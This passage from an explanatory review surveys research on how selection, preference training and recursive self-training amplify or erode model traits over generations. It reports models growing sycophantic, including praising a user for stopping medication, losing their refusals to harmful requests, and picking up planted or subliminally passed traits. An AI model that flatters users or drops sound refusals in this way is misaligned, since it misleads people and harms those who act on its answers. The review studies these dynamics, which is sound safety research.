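Repeatedly picking favourites is closely related to preference training. After t rounds with very large K, the probability of an output is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the first model's probability. This is the RLHF formula with β = 1/t, so ten rounds push a model as far as RLHF would in theory with β = 0.1, without a reward model or any training on rejected answers. RLHF also compounds when a developer repeats it with the same preferences, using the previous model as the reference. At β = 0.1, an answer that 55% of people prefer appears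 88% of the time after one generation and 98% after two.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 of them using the K-choice rule, and retrained the model. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes after ten rounds.

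Their other test is more relevant to values. They rewarded images for the classifier's confidence, regardless of which class it assigned. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. Similarly, a curator of text who rewards clear, assured answers could unintentionally favour the opinions that tend to be expressed that way.

Some evidence suggests that flattery has a reward advantage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which some kinds of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, grew stronger after RLHF. Those studies suggest that people's preferences for agreeable answers may be responsible. They measured one round of training rather than a loop.

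### When the developer and the public both choose

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a training loop with two curators, the model's owner and the public. The owner picks from a model's outputs by the K-choice rule and trains the next model on those it picks. The public then uses the same rule to choose which of the new model's outputs to share, and those join the data for the next round. The original human data shrinks towards zero as a share of the total.

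Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to quit their job, and its answers can be encouraging, cautious, neutral or blunt. Falahati and colleagues prove that the final result depends on how much the two sides' favourites overlap:

- *Complete overlap.* If both sides like encouraging answers best, only encouraging answers survive. Perfect agreement removes variety.
- *Partial overlap.* If the owner likes encouraging and neutral answers equally, and the public likes encouraging and blunt ones equally, only the encouraging answers survive.
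- *No overlap.* If the owner likes neutral and cautious answers equally, and the public likes blunt ones best but prefers cautious to neutral, only the cautious answers survive. The owner decides which answers are possible, and the public chooses among them.

The owner's advantage in the last case depends on how the loop handles the public's choices. If the owner and the public filter the same outputs one after the other, each choosing from a very large pool, the update multiplies every probability by e raised to the owner's reward and then by e raised to the public's. The two rewards therefore add up, and the order of filtering makes no difference. Such a loop would converge on the answers with the highest total reward, which might not be the answers that either side rates highest.

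The experiments don't show which of these happens in practice. Falahati and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 using an owner's and a public's preferences for sentence length. When both wanted four words, the average reached four within ten rounds. When the public wanted five or six words and the owner wanted fewer, the average settled at around four. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words would be a win for the owner if the range was three to four, but a compromise if it was one to three.

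They also prove an impossibility theorem. If the two sides have different favourites, no loop of this kind can meet all of these conditions:

- *Full coverage:* outputs that only the owner likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both keep a lasting share.
- *Symmetric influence:* the final result would be the same if the two sides swapped preferences.
- *Independence from the starting point:* any two initial models that can produce every possible output lead to the same final result.

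Falahati and colleagues conclude that designers must decide which condition to give up. But their other theorems imply that designers have less choice than this suggests, because full coverage fails whenever the two sides differ. At least one side then loses the outputs that it alone likes best. To keep them, a developer would have to change the selection rule, for example by reserving a share of the training data for each side's favourites.

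### When several models learn from one another

When a single model learns only from its own outputs, more curation always brings it closer to what the curators like. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that more curation can fail to do this when two models train on each other's outputs. Each model in their system learns from a mixture of real data, raw synthetic data and curated synthetic data, with enough real data for the system to settle. They calculate how the final models would change if one model received slightly more curated data.

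In a simplified version of their argument, one model writes captions for images and another draws images from captions. Suppose curators pick captions that are 1 point more accurate than usual but 2 points less detailed. The image model learns from these captions and draws plainer pictures. When the caption model learns from those pictures, half of the previous round's loss of detail carries over, and accuracy falls by the same amount. If accuracy and detail both start at zero, the scores change as follows.

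| Round | Accuracy | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Final | −1 | −4 |

The curators chose more accurate captions every time, but the captions ended up less accurate than they would have been without curation. Doubling the amount of curation would double this loss of accuracy.

In Zhang and colleagues' own numerical example, the feedback is too strong for training to settle at the point they analyse, because a deviation can grow by a factor of about 1.6 in each full round. The example above shows that the reversal can also happen in a system that settles. In their simulations with bell curves, Zhang and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. When the two models influenced each other strongly, additional curation of one model still helped that model but made the other worse by its own users' standards. They also report that more curation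 did not always improve alignment in experiments with image generators and with small language models that summarised and paraphrased text.

They prove that curation helps if it pushes the model almost directly towards what its users want and the other model doesn't distort that push too much. A developer can check the direction of the push on its own model, but the distortion is harder to estimate because it depends on how another company trains.

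### Filters that reward what is typical or what is good

Selection can also preserve something that would otherwise disappear. Riis compares two rules for publishing text. Under *descriptive* publication, writers publish whatever is likely given existing text. *Normative* publication instead rewards a separate quality, such as correctness or novelty. In both cases, the writers are simple models that use only a short context but can look several tokens ahead before choosing each token.

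For example, in computer code, an opening bracket may need a closing one fifty tokens later, and a model that sees only the last few tokens can't keep track of it. If any output from such models that looks normal is published, code with unmatched brackets enters the collection and later models learn from it. But if a filter runs the code and rejects what fails, the long-range pattern survives.

According to Riis's Theorem 2, a collection of text can be stable under descriptive publication only if it is *shallow*, meaning that a short-context model can reproduce its longer patterns too, so looking ahead no longer helps. Under normative publication with a standard that short-context models can't meet, the stable collection keeps some deeper structure. Riis measures this structure by the KL divergence between the collection's longer sequences and those a short-context model would generate. The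 divergence is at most L · log₂ s bits, where L is the number of tokens the writers look ahead and s is the number of different tokens. In a test with five tokens and a lookahead of two, the limit was 4.64 bits. Over 40 rounds, the divergence fell almost to zero under descriptive publication and levelled off above zero under normative publication.

The theorem is about patterns in sequences of tokens, so applying it to values is an inference. A filter that keeps refusals because they resemble earlier refusals might preserve the apologetic wording but lose the judgement about when to refuse. A filter that checks whether each refusal was justified could preserve the judgement as well. But a rule that rewards answers for pleasing the user is also normative in Riis's sense, and it would sustain flattery just as reliably.

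### Fixed rewards, perfect fitting and endless rounds

Ferbach and colleagues and Falahati and colleagues both assume that curators' tastes never change. The assumption matters because the odds of a disposition depend on the sum of its reward advantages over all rounds. If users enjoyed flattery for five rounds and then disliked it just as strongly for five more, flattery would rise from 2% to 20% and then return to 2%. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that a model's outputs may change what people like. People might tire of a habit as it spreads, which would limit it, or come to expect it, which would make it spread faster.

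The selection theorems for curated outputs also assume that each new model reproduces the chosen outputs exactly. With finite samples, neutral drift can remove a rare disposition before selection spreads it. Neural networks also generalise. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained applied their new preference to work and family questions absent from their training data. Selection for one kind of answer could therefore change behaviour in situations that no curator reviewed, and the formulas can't predict how.

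Finally, many of the results describe what happens after infinitely many rounds, but developers will run only a few. A developer could estimate the speed in advance by asking curators to compare answers with and without a disposition. If curators prefer answers with the disposition 62% of the time, it grows from 2% to half of all outputs in about eight rounds under the K-choice rule with very large K, compared with about 97 rounds if they prefer them 51% of the time.

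## Experiments and a real case in which behaviour shifted over generations

In theory, selection can turn a rare habit into a dominant one within ten or twenty rounds. Researchers have tested whether this happens in practice by running training loops and measuring political slant, gender bias and refusals in each generation. Outside the laboratory, ChatGPT mentioned goblins increasingly often over several versions.

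The loops differ in which model each generation starts from. In a *restart* design, researchers train every generation from the same starting model, so only the data passes from one generation to the next. In a *carry-over* design, they continue training the previous generation's model, so changes in its weights build up as well. If a bias grows under carry-over, the generated text may not be the only cause, because extra training on any narrow dataset can also change a model.

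### Political slant in GPT-2

An early test of political bias used GPT-2, a 2019 model that was already badly outdated. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles from 2012 to 2018, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. GPT-2 then wrote an artificial version of every article, block by block, as in Shumailov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. The next generation trained only on these artificial articles, and the process continued for ten generations. Wang and colleagues write that they fine-tuned GPT-2 "iteratively", which suggests that each generation started from the previous generation's model, but their description would also fit starting again from the original GPT-2 each time.

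To measure the slant, they trained a separate classifier on news from 97 outlets. It was fairly reliable on human-written articles it had not seen, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.92 out of 1.

Before fine-tuning, 47.9% of GPT-2's articles were centre-leaning and 46.8% were right-leaning, leaving about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. That share then rose to 67.6% by generation 6 and levelled off. The centre-leaning share stayed near 35% throughout fine-tuning, so the left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared.

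Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token when it generated the articles in the main setup. If a model would otherwise lean right in 55% of cases and left in 45%, always choosing the more likely option makes it lean right every time. The slant also grew with two other generation methods, but one of them, beam search, also favours likely text.

Meanwhile, the writing had become mostly repetitive and incoherent by generation 10, although the repetition had improved its perplexity. The classifier was trained on real news, so its labels for such text are weak evidence. The earlier generations are better evidence. Wang and colleagues followed one NBC News article that was critical of Donald Trump's immigration policy. By generation 4, GPT-2's version praised Trump as "a man of action". But GPT-2 had already replaced the article's "undocumented" immigrants with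 "illegal" ones at generation 0, before it had trained on any synthetic text.

Training partly on real data stopped the rightward drift. When the researchers kept 10% of the real articles in every round, or accumulated all the earlier data, about 42% of the articles leaned right at generation 10, a lower share than GPT-2's before any fine-tuning.

In the published version of *Bias Amplification* (2025), Wang and colleagues conclude that bias keeps growing even when developers prevent model collapse. This conclusion seems to rest on a second setup, in which they first trained GPT-2 only on centre-leaning articles. The centre-leaning share of its output then rose from about 73% to 88%, even though real articles stayed in the training data. But all of those real articles leaned to the centre, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have scored 100%. Repeated training was bringing GPT-2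 closer to its human data. That is a problem if the human data is one-sided, but the result doesn't show that a bias can grow when a model keeps training on a representative sample of human writing.

Wang and colleagues also argue that bias and collapse have different causes inside the model. In a 2024 analysis, they compared 66 saved versions of GPT-2 and looked for neurons whose weights changed along with each problem. Of 9,216 neurons, 553 had weights that changed along with the political slant, and only one had weights that changed along with the quality of the text. This is weak evidence for separate causes, since many neurons could each contribute a little to the loss of quality without any of them passing a statistical test. Their simulations support the claim better, because they show that bias can grow without any sampling error, as the theory of selection would predict.

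Later work suggests that the drift to the right was not a general rule. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) used four newer models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. In each generation they picked one at random and fine-tuned a fresh copy on 4,000 posts from a pool that kept all earlier text and gained new human posts every round. The loop strengthened, weakened or reversed the initial bias, depending on the political lean of the human posts.

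Kovač and colleagues also found that text from one kind of website had little influence on what the models wrote for another. If this holds for large models, a model's Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles could drift in different directions, and a single average score for political lean could miss both changes.

### Gender gaps in short biographies

A model can also become less fair without changing its opinions, for example by getting worse at recognising a woman as a lawyer. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained it on 27,752 short biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions.

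The model then generated new biographies, and each new set replaced the last. In the main version, it saw the first 30 tokens of each human biography and wrote the rest, so slightly more than half of the text was synthetic. The researchers ran the loop both with carry-over and with restart.

To test for bias, they gave each model human biographies that it had not seen and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as attorney or paralegal. For each profession they subtracted the share of women it recognised correctly from the share of men. They then combined the differences into one number:

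gap = √( average of (rate for men − rate for women)² )

If the rates differ by 30 percentage points in one profession and not at all in another, the gap is √(900/2), or about 21. Squaring the differences stops a lead for men in one profession from cancelling a lead for women in another.

The table shows the results under carry-over, next to a control in which the model kept training on the human biographies. The researchers measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. The first round is the same in every column because all the models began with one round of training on human text.

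| Rounds of training | Human text: gap | Human text: MMLU | Half-synthetic biographies: gap | Half-synthetic biographies: MMLU | Fully synthetic biographies: gap | Fully synthetic biographies: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 2 | 12.6 | 40.3% | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 3 | 11.3 | 38.2% | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 4 | 12.4 | 36.3% | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
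| 5 | 12.6 | 34.6% | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 6 | not run | not run | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

With the half-synthetic biographies, the gap had already widened after one round of generated text, although MMLU scores had hardly changed. Proskurina and colleagues call this pattern *fairness collapse* and suggest using it as an early warning of model collapse.

The control makes the result more convincing but changes its interpretation. After five rounds, models trained on human text and on half-synthetic text scored less than one point apart on MMLU. Repeated training on a small set of biographies therefore probably caused most of the loss of general ability, whoever wrote them. But the gap widened only with synthetic text. So in this version, the widening gap was not really an early sign of the later decline, because most of it would have happened anyway.

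The researchers also point out that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while bias grew. But they measured it on each generation's own training text, so the improvement mainly shows that the text had become more predictable. Perplexity on human writing might have been worse.

Some professions changed far more than the average. At first, the model recognised male attorneys 21 percentage points more often than female ones. By the end, the gap was 49 points. The incorrect option was "paralegal". For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 points to 43. Not every gap widened. The gap in favour of male rappers shrank from 15 points to 5, and for fashion and other models, a 21-point gap in favour of women became a 24-point gap in favour of men within one generation. Proskurina and colleagues give single figures without error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise.

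The fully synthetic biographies show why the gap can be misleading on its own. The model wrote each of these from scratch after seeing three human examples. The gap grew quickly at first, then returned almost to its starting size. By then the model's MMLU score was about what random guessing would achieve, and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap probably shrank because the model was getting the professions of more people of both sexes wrong.

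Under restart, the half-synthetic biographies widened the gap from 13.2 to 17.5 in the first generation, and it reached 17.9 after the fifth. Because almost all of the increase came in the first generation, this is better evidence that generated text can add bias than that the bias keeps building up. With fully synthetic biographies, the gap widened more gradually, to 18.9.

The sampling temperature may be partly responsible. Proskurina and colleagues generated the half-synthetic text at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly favours likely words. A model that calls a nurse "she" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so about 82% of the time at 0.9. If each new model copied its training text exactly, the share would reach about 91% after five rounds.

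Other measures of bias moved in different directions. One score for gender stereotypes, SoFA, doubled over the five half-synthetic generations under carry-over. But on CrowS-Pairs, a test that offers a stereotyped sentence and a nearly identical alternative, the model chose the stereotype slightly less often, down from 58% to 56%. The study covers only one small model and one set of English biographies.

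There is some evidence that gender bias doesn't always grow. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), researchers had Google's Gemma 2 generate instructions for three rounds, using its earlier outputs as inputs. The bias tended towards a similar level whatever the starting data. Such a loop would add bias to fairly neutral data and remove some from heavily biased data.

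### Refusals under recursive self-distillation

The largest shift in any of these experiments was in refusals. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), the initial models refused most harmful requests and the final ones complied with nearly all of them, even though none of the initial training answers was harmful.

*Self-distillation* trains a model to answer as it would if it had seen some extra text. For example, a developer who is tired of adding "be concise" to every request could train the model to be concise without it. The same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees the request and the extra text, or *cue*, while the student sees only the request. Training reduces the difference between their predictions for each token of an answer:

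loss = Σ KL( π(next token | x, f, answer so far) ‖ π(next token | x, answer so far) )

Here x is the request, f is the cue, and π gives the model's probabilities. The loss is zero when adding the cue no longer changes the model's predictions.

In *recursive* self-distillation, the student becomes the next teacher. It is given the cue again, in addition to what it has already learned, and the next student learns from the result. This is carry-over with very small generations, each a single weight update on a single answer. One of the Qwen models in the main results had gone through 120 such updates, far less training than normally separates one released model from the next.

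The method has two versions. In the *off-policy* version, the teacher writes the answer with the cue in view, and the student learns to reproduce it. In the *on-policy* version, the student writes the answer without the cue, the teacher computes the probability of each token given the cue, and training moves the student towards those probabilities. The on-policy loss also swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence.

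Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful requests on topics such as weapons, violence, theft, hacking and self-harm. They trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. At the start, both models refused all 20 requests or gave what the researchers considered a safe answer. Phi-4 often changed the subject to something harmless, while Qwen3 usually just declined.

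Two of the cues, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", had nothing to do with safety. When the researchers added them to requests to the original models, compliance stayed the same or fell. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other harmful requests, using a separate model to judge whether each answer complied. After off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. With "I like Owls", compliance reached 89% for Phi-4. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent" and to 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". The control cue left compliance about the same or lowered it.

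These figures come from near the worst point in each run, because the researchers chose the point in training at which the model scored highest for harmful behaviour on a separate set of questions, as long as no more than 5% of its answers were broken. The refusals disappeared before the text degenerated. With further training, the models eventually produced nonsense or repeated the cue.

The models' other abilities hardly changed. They did about as well as before on school maths problems and on following precise instructions, such as keeping to a required length, so a developer who ran only tests like these would have missed the problem.

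### Why would a harmless cue weaken refusals?

Compliance rose only when the teacher changed along with the student, so the safe answers themselves were not the cause. It fell slightly when Abdel Sadek and colleagues fine-tuned the original models on the teacher's first 20 answers, and it did not rise when they kept the original model as the teacher throughout.

Compounding could explain this. Suppose a cue doubles the odds that a model starts an answer by complying, from 1:999 to 2:999. With a fixed teacher, the student's odds stay at 2:999. If each student becomes the next teacher, the cue can double the odds again each time, and after ten doublings they are about even. Some traits also grew over successive rounds in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs.

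The researchers think the first few tokens are especially important. They compared each updated model with the original and found that the predictions had changed most at the beginning of the answer. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already found that safety training mainly affects those first tokens. A model that starts with "I'm sorry" will usually go on to refuse, so a small change in the opening words can change the whole answer. On this account, the control cue would be safe because it makes the usual opening of a refusal even more likely.

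The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. The harmless cues did not make the original models more compliant, and sometimes made them less so. If each round repeated the cue's first effect, compliance should have stayed level or fallen. Nobody has shown what turns a neutral or slightly cautious change into a permissive one.

The effect also depended on model size. In tests with six Qwen3 models, compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to cues, which gives the student more to learn. But the smaller models complied more often at the start, so their compliance had less room to rise.

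### Praise for refusing

Few developers would train a model to act as if somebody had just told it they like owls, so the researchers tried a more realistic version in which a second model, Qwen3 8B, acted as a friendly user. It played either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person, and was instructed to accept refusals and never push for an answer. In the on-policy version, it praised every answer, and the early answers were refusals.

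Qwen3 14B still became less safe. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to as much as 55% with on-policy training and 64% with off-policy training.

The instructions given to the simulated users may explain part of the increase. In the on-policy version, the users had to praise whatever the model wrote, including its compliance once it began to comply. In the off-policy version, they asked in advance for clear and useful explanations, which could encourage a model to provide them. Real users do much the same, so the result is still relevant to developers who train on conversations.

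Adding harmless requests to the training set did not reliably preserve refusals. When only five of the 20 requests were harmful, compliance after off-policy training still reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4, although it fell to 14% for Qwen3 with on-policy training. Training only on randomly chosen harmless requests did not weaken refusals, but training on certain harmless requests did.

All of these results come from two families of open-weight models and a training set of 20 requests. Commercial developers train on far more varied data, usually including examples of good refusals, and would choose a cue for a reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test whether refusals also weaken when a developer uses recursive self-distillation to improve something useful, such as coding. They list this as an open question, and it is probably the most important one because developers would be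 likely to use the method this way.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change in deployed models. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The company wasn't especially worried, but a few months later GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

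Most of the mentions of goblins came from one optional setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had used during reinforcement learning to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the signal tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Nobody had intended to reward these words, but, as in Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, the reward also favoured something that happened to accompany its target.

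The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked it during training and found that mentions without the Nerdy instructions started from a much lower level but rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, so this is good evidence that training for one context changed the model's behaviour in others.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward makes creature words more common in the model's answers. Some of these answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words even more common. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

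OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models in ChatGPT, fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without the setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

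GPT-5.5 may be an example of a habit passing from one generation to the next through generated data, but OpenAI does not measure how much the reuse of outputs contributed. The old reward may still have been part of GPT-5.5's training, since that training began before the company knew about the problem. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's weights, so the case can't be classed as restart or carry-over. To separate these causes, the company would have to train the same model with and without the reused examples and compare how often each version mentions goblins.

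Mentioning goblins is a verbal habit, and it is weak evidence about whether a model's values would spread in the same way. The habit was also unusually easy to find, because OpenAI could count a word across millions of conversations, trace it to a reward and search the training data for it. If a model became slightly more willing to agree with its users, there would be no single word to search for, and the change could continue for longer before anyone noticed.

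## The view that traits persist or fade instead of growing

Published cases may make drift look more common than it is, because a habit that spreads from model to model, like ChatGPT's goblins, attracts much more attention than one that stays level or dies out. To search for growth more systematically, Roe and colleagues planted traits in language models, trained each generation on its predecessor's output, and evaluated over 1,000 models. The trait held steady or faded in most of these training loops.

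### Seven planted traits

The traits ranged from silly to worrying:

- *Bliss:* a mystical, emotionally effusive tone.
- *Lucky:* superstitious optimism.
- *Hopelessness:* for example, telling a user that a coin flip would be more reliable than the model's advice.
- *Sycophancy:* for example, calling it a genius move to replace all one's books with rocks.
- *Misanthropy:* cynicism about human nature.
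- *NVIDIA bear:* pessimism about the chipmaker's shares.
- *Misalignment:* in practice, risky financial advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up.

To plant a trait, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples written by a language model, in some runs fewer than 30. This seed model then answered everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. Most of their loops used restart, meaning that they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had that copy answer questions in turn, and repeated the process.

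GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each generation's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. If s is the average trait score, M_seed the seed model and M_j the model at generation j, a run counted as growth when

max over j ≥ 4 of [ s(M_j) − s(M_seed) ] ≥ 15.

The 15-point threshold keeps noise in the judge's scores from looking like growth. It also hides slow change, because a trait that gained two points a generation would need eight generations to qualify. A trait on which the seed model already scored above 85 could never qualify.

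### Growth was rare and hard to repeat

With supervised fine-tuning, small changes in the amount of data determined whether a trait grew or faded. The lucky trait grew in Qwen3-4B when the researchers used 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per generation. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by generation 6. Larger training sets stabilized traits without strengthening them. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, the bliss trait stayed roughly level, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 generations.

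This looks a lot like neutral drift. If 40% of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 answers typically differs from that figure by about 9 percentage points, and the errors from a couple of rounds could add up to 15 points. In a sample of 1,000, the typical difference is 1.5 points.

Roe and colleagues then repeated runs of this kind with new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, the trait grew in 43 of 170 reruns, or 25%. Hopelessness grew in 36 of its 60 reruns, so chance alone can't explain its growth. The other traits grew in only 7 of 110.

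When the researchers also planted the trait again from scratch, it grew in just 1 of 170 reruns. That figure makes growth look rarer than it is, because the planting often failed. For hopelessness, 14 seed examples were enough to raise the trait score above 5%, and 16 raised it above 40%. With a different random seed, the same 16 examples could leave the model with almost no hopelessness for the loop to amplify. The reruns with the original seed model are a better guide to how often growth recurs.

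The team also tested documents instead of chat answers, since web text enters a model's training as documents. They gave each model an opening line, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and had it continue the text. Across three traits and four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, the trait grew in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4%. In the clearest examples, involving bliss and misalignment, it grew with 30 documents per generation but not with 50. In a few of these cases, the trait still grew under different training settings, so they were less sensitive to those settings than the chat results.

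Real pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so 50 documents are a very small stand-in for it. Still, if traits grow mostly because samples are small, larger training sets should make that growth rarer.

### Imitation loses some of the trait

Roe and colleagues attribute the fading to lossy imitation. Each fresh copy starts with the original model's habits and learns the trait only from a limited number of answers. If each copy picks up 90% of its predecessor's trait, only 35% of the original strength is left after ten generations. The loss can be much smaller, as in the runs with large training sets, but copying alone provides no mechanism for the trait to grow.

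This doesn't contradict the theory of selection. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, flattery spreads because curators choose flattering answers more often than plain ones. Nobody chose among the answers in these supervised loops, so a hopeless or flattering answer had no advantage over any other. The gender gap that Proskurina and colleagues measured under restart followed a similar pattern with half-synthetic biographies. Nearly all of the increase came in the first generation.

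When a trait did grow under supervised fine-tuning, the writing usually got worse. The model with the highest luck score almost reached the maximum by producing little except luck-related emojis. A hopeless version of Llama 3.3 70B repeated "I'm sorry" over and over. In the document loops, the model with the misalignment trait wrote short, repetitive insults that were still roughly grammatical.

The two changes probably have a common cause. A model whose output narrows to a trait's most typical phrases will score higher for the trait than one that also gives useful advice, and repetitive phrases are easy for the next model to copy. Roe and colleagues call collapse a partial shield against amplification, because a model that answers in emojis is no longer much use to anyone, including an attacker who planted the trait.

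But this protection depends on somebody noticing the damage, and it was weakest for sycophancy. Models that became more sycophantic fell into repetitive praise, but their answers stayed fluent on the surface. They called it brave or inspiring to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils, and never advised against either. People who enjoy praise might not see this as a fault.

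### The exception: preference training with carry-over

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation (DPO). Roe and colleagues tested four traits in Qwen3-4B. They took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newest version best. Each generation started from its predecessor's weights.

Bliss grew strongly. The lucky trait rose or held steady in most settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Growth appeared across a wide range of settings, whereas under supervised fine-tuning it appeared only in isolated cases.

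The early generations scored almost the same as the original model, so a developer who tested only those could have missed the problem. To see how a trait can grow from such a small start, suppose that each round of DPO raises the trait score by the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers. The table starts with a seed model that scores one point above the original.

| Rounds after the seed model | Carry-over, rejected answers from the original model | Carry-over, rejected answers from two generations back | Restart, rejected answers from the original model |
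|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 | 1 |

With carry-over and rejected answers from the original model, the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens every round, so the trait rises by more each time. If the rejected answers come from the model two generations back, the gap stays at one point, but the trait still rises by a point every round. With restart, each model starts at zero and only regains the point its predecessor had. Roe and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, though it was less regular. The trait also grew reliably when they took the rejected answers from two generations back, so even a small difference between recent versions can be enough to make it grow.

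The setting β, which keeps a model close to its reference copy, didn't prevent the growth here because the reference in each generation was the model that generation started from. After ten generations, the reference could be far from the original model.

The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most of the lucky runs, although three runs with a weak tie and a lot of data lost much of their coherence. But sentences became far shorter by generation 4, and the bliss model's answers became strings of brief reassurances. Roe and colleagues consider this setting the most worrying because a model can become much more biased while still appearing to work.

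When each generation restarted from the original model, the trait almost never grew. It grew only when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, and even then it stopped rising after the second generation. One restart test used 600 preference pairs per generation, as many as in five rounds of 120, and scores rose only slightly. The amount of training is therefore unlikely to explain why the trait grows when training carries over from one generation to the next.

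Carry-over alone didn't reliably make traits grow either. When Qwen3-4B was trained on documents without preference training, carry-over produced no clear growth. With supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 reruns under carry-over and 20 of 30 under restart. In these experiments, traits grew reliably only with both carry-over and a contrast between preferred and rejected answers. However, refusals disappeared without any such contrast in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' carry-over loop.

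Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another. This seems sensible, but they tested it against a mild form of preference, in which simulated users preferred the newest model's answers regardless of content. Real users may compare two answers from the same model and pick the more flattering one. That preference would change the data as well as the weights, so restarting the chain of rounds might not stop its effects. They name sycophancy as a natural candidate for growth under user feedback, but it was not among the four traits in their DPO tests.

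### Traits in data that never mentions them

In all of these loops, a reader could have seen the trait in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that never mentions it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and discard any output containing anything else. They then train a student model on the remaining sequences, and the student sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues published a version of their work in *Nature* in 2026. According to the publisher's site Nature Asia, they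 acknowledge that traits such as favourite animals and trees are simplistic.

### An owl preference over ten generations

The early experiments on subliminal learning covered a single round of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten rounds.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 90 examples whose answers all named the owl. The resulting teacher model wrote 30,000 continuations of random number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits, spaces and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining continuations and then wrote the numbers for the next generation, again in a restart design. No model after the teacher trained on the word "owl". The researchers ran three such chains, each with its own teacher.

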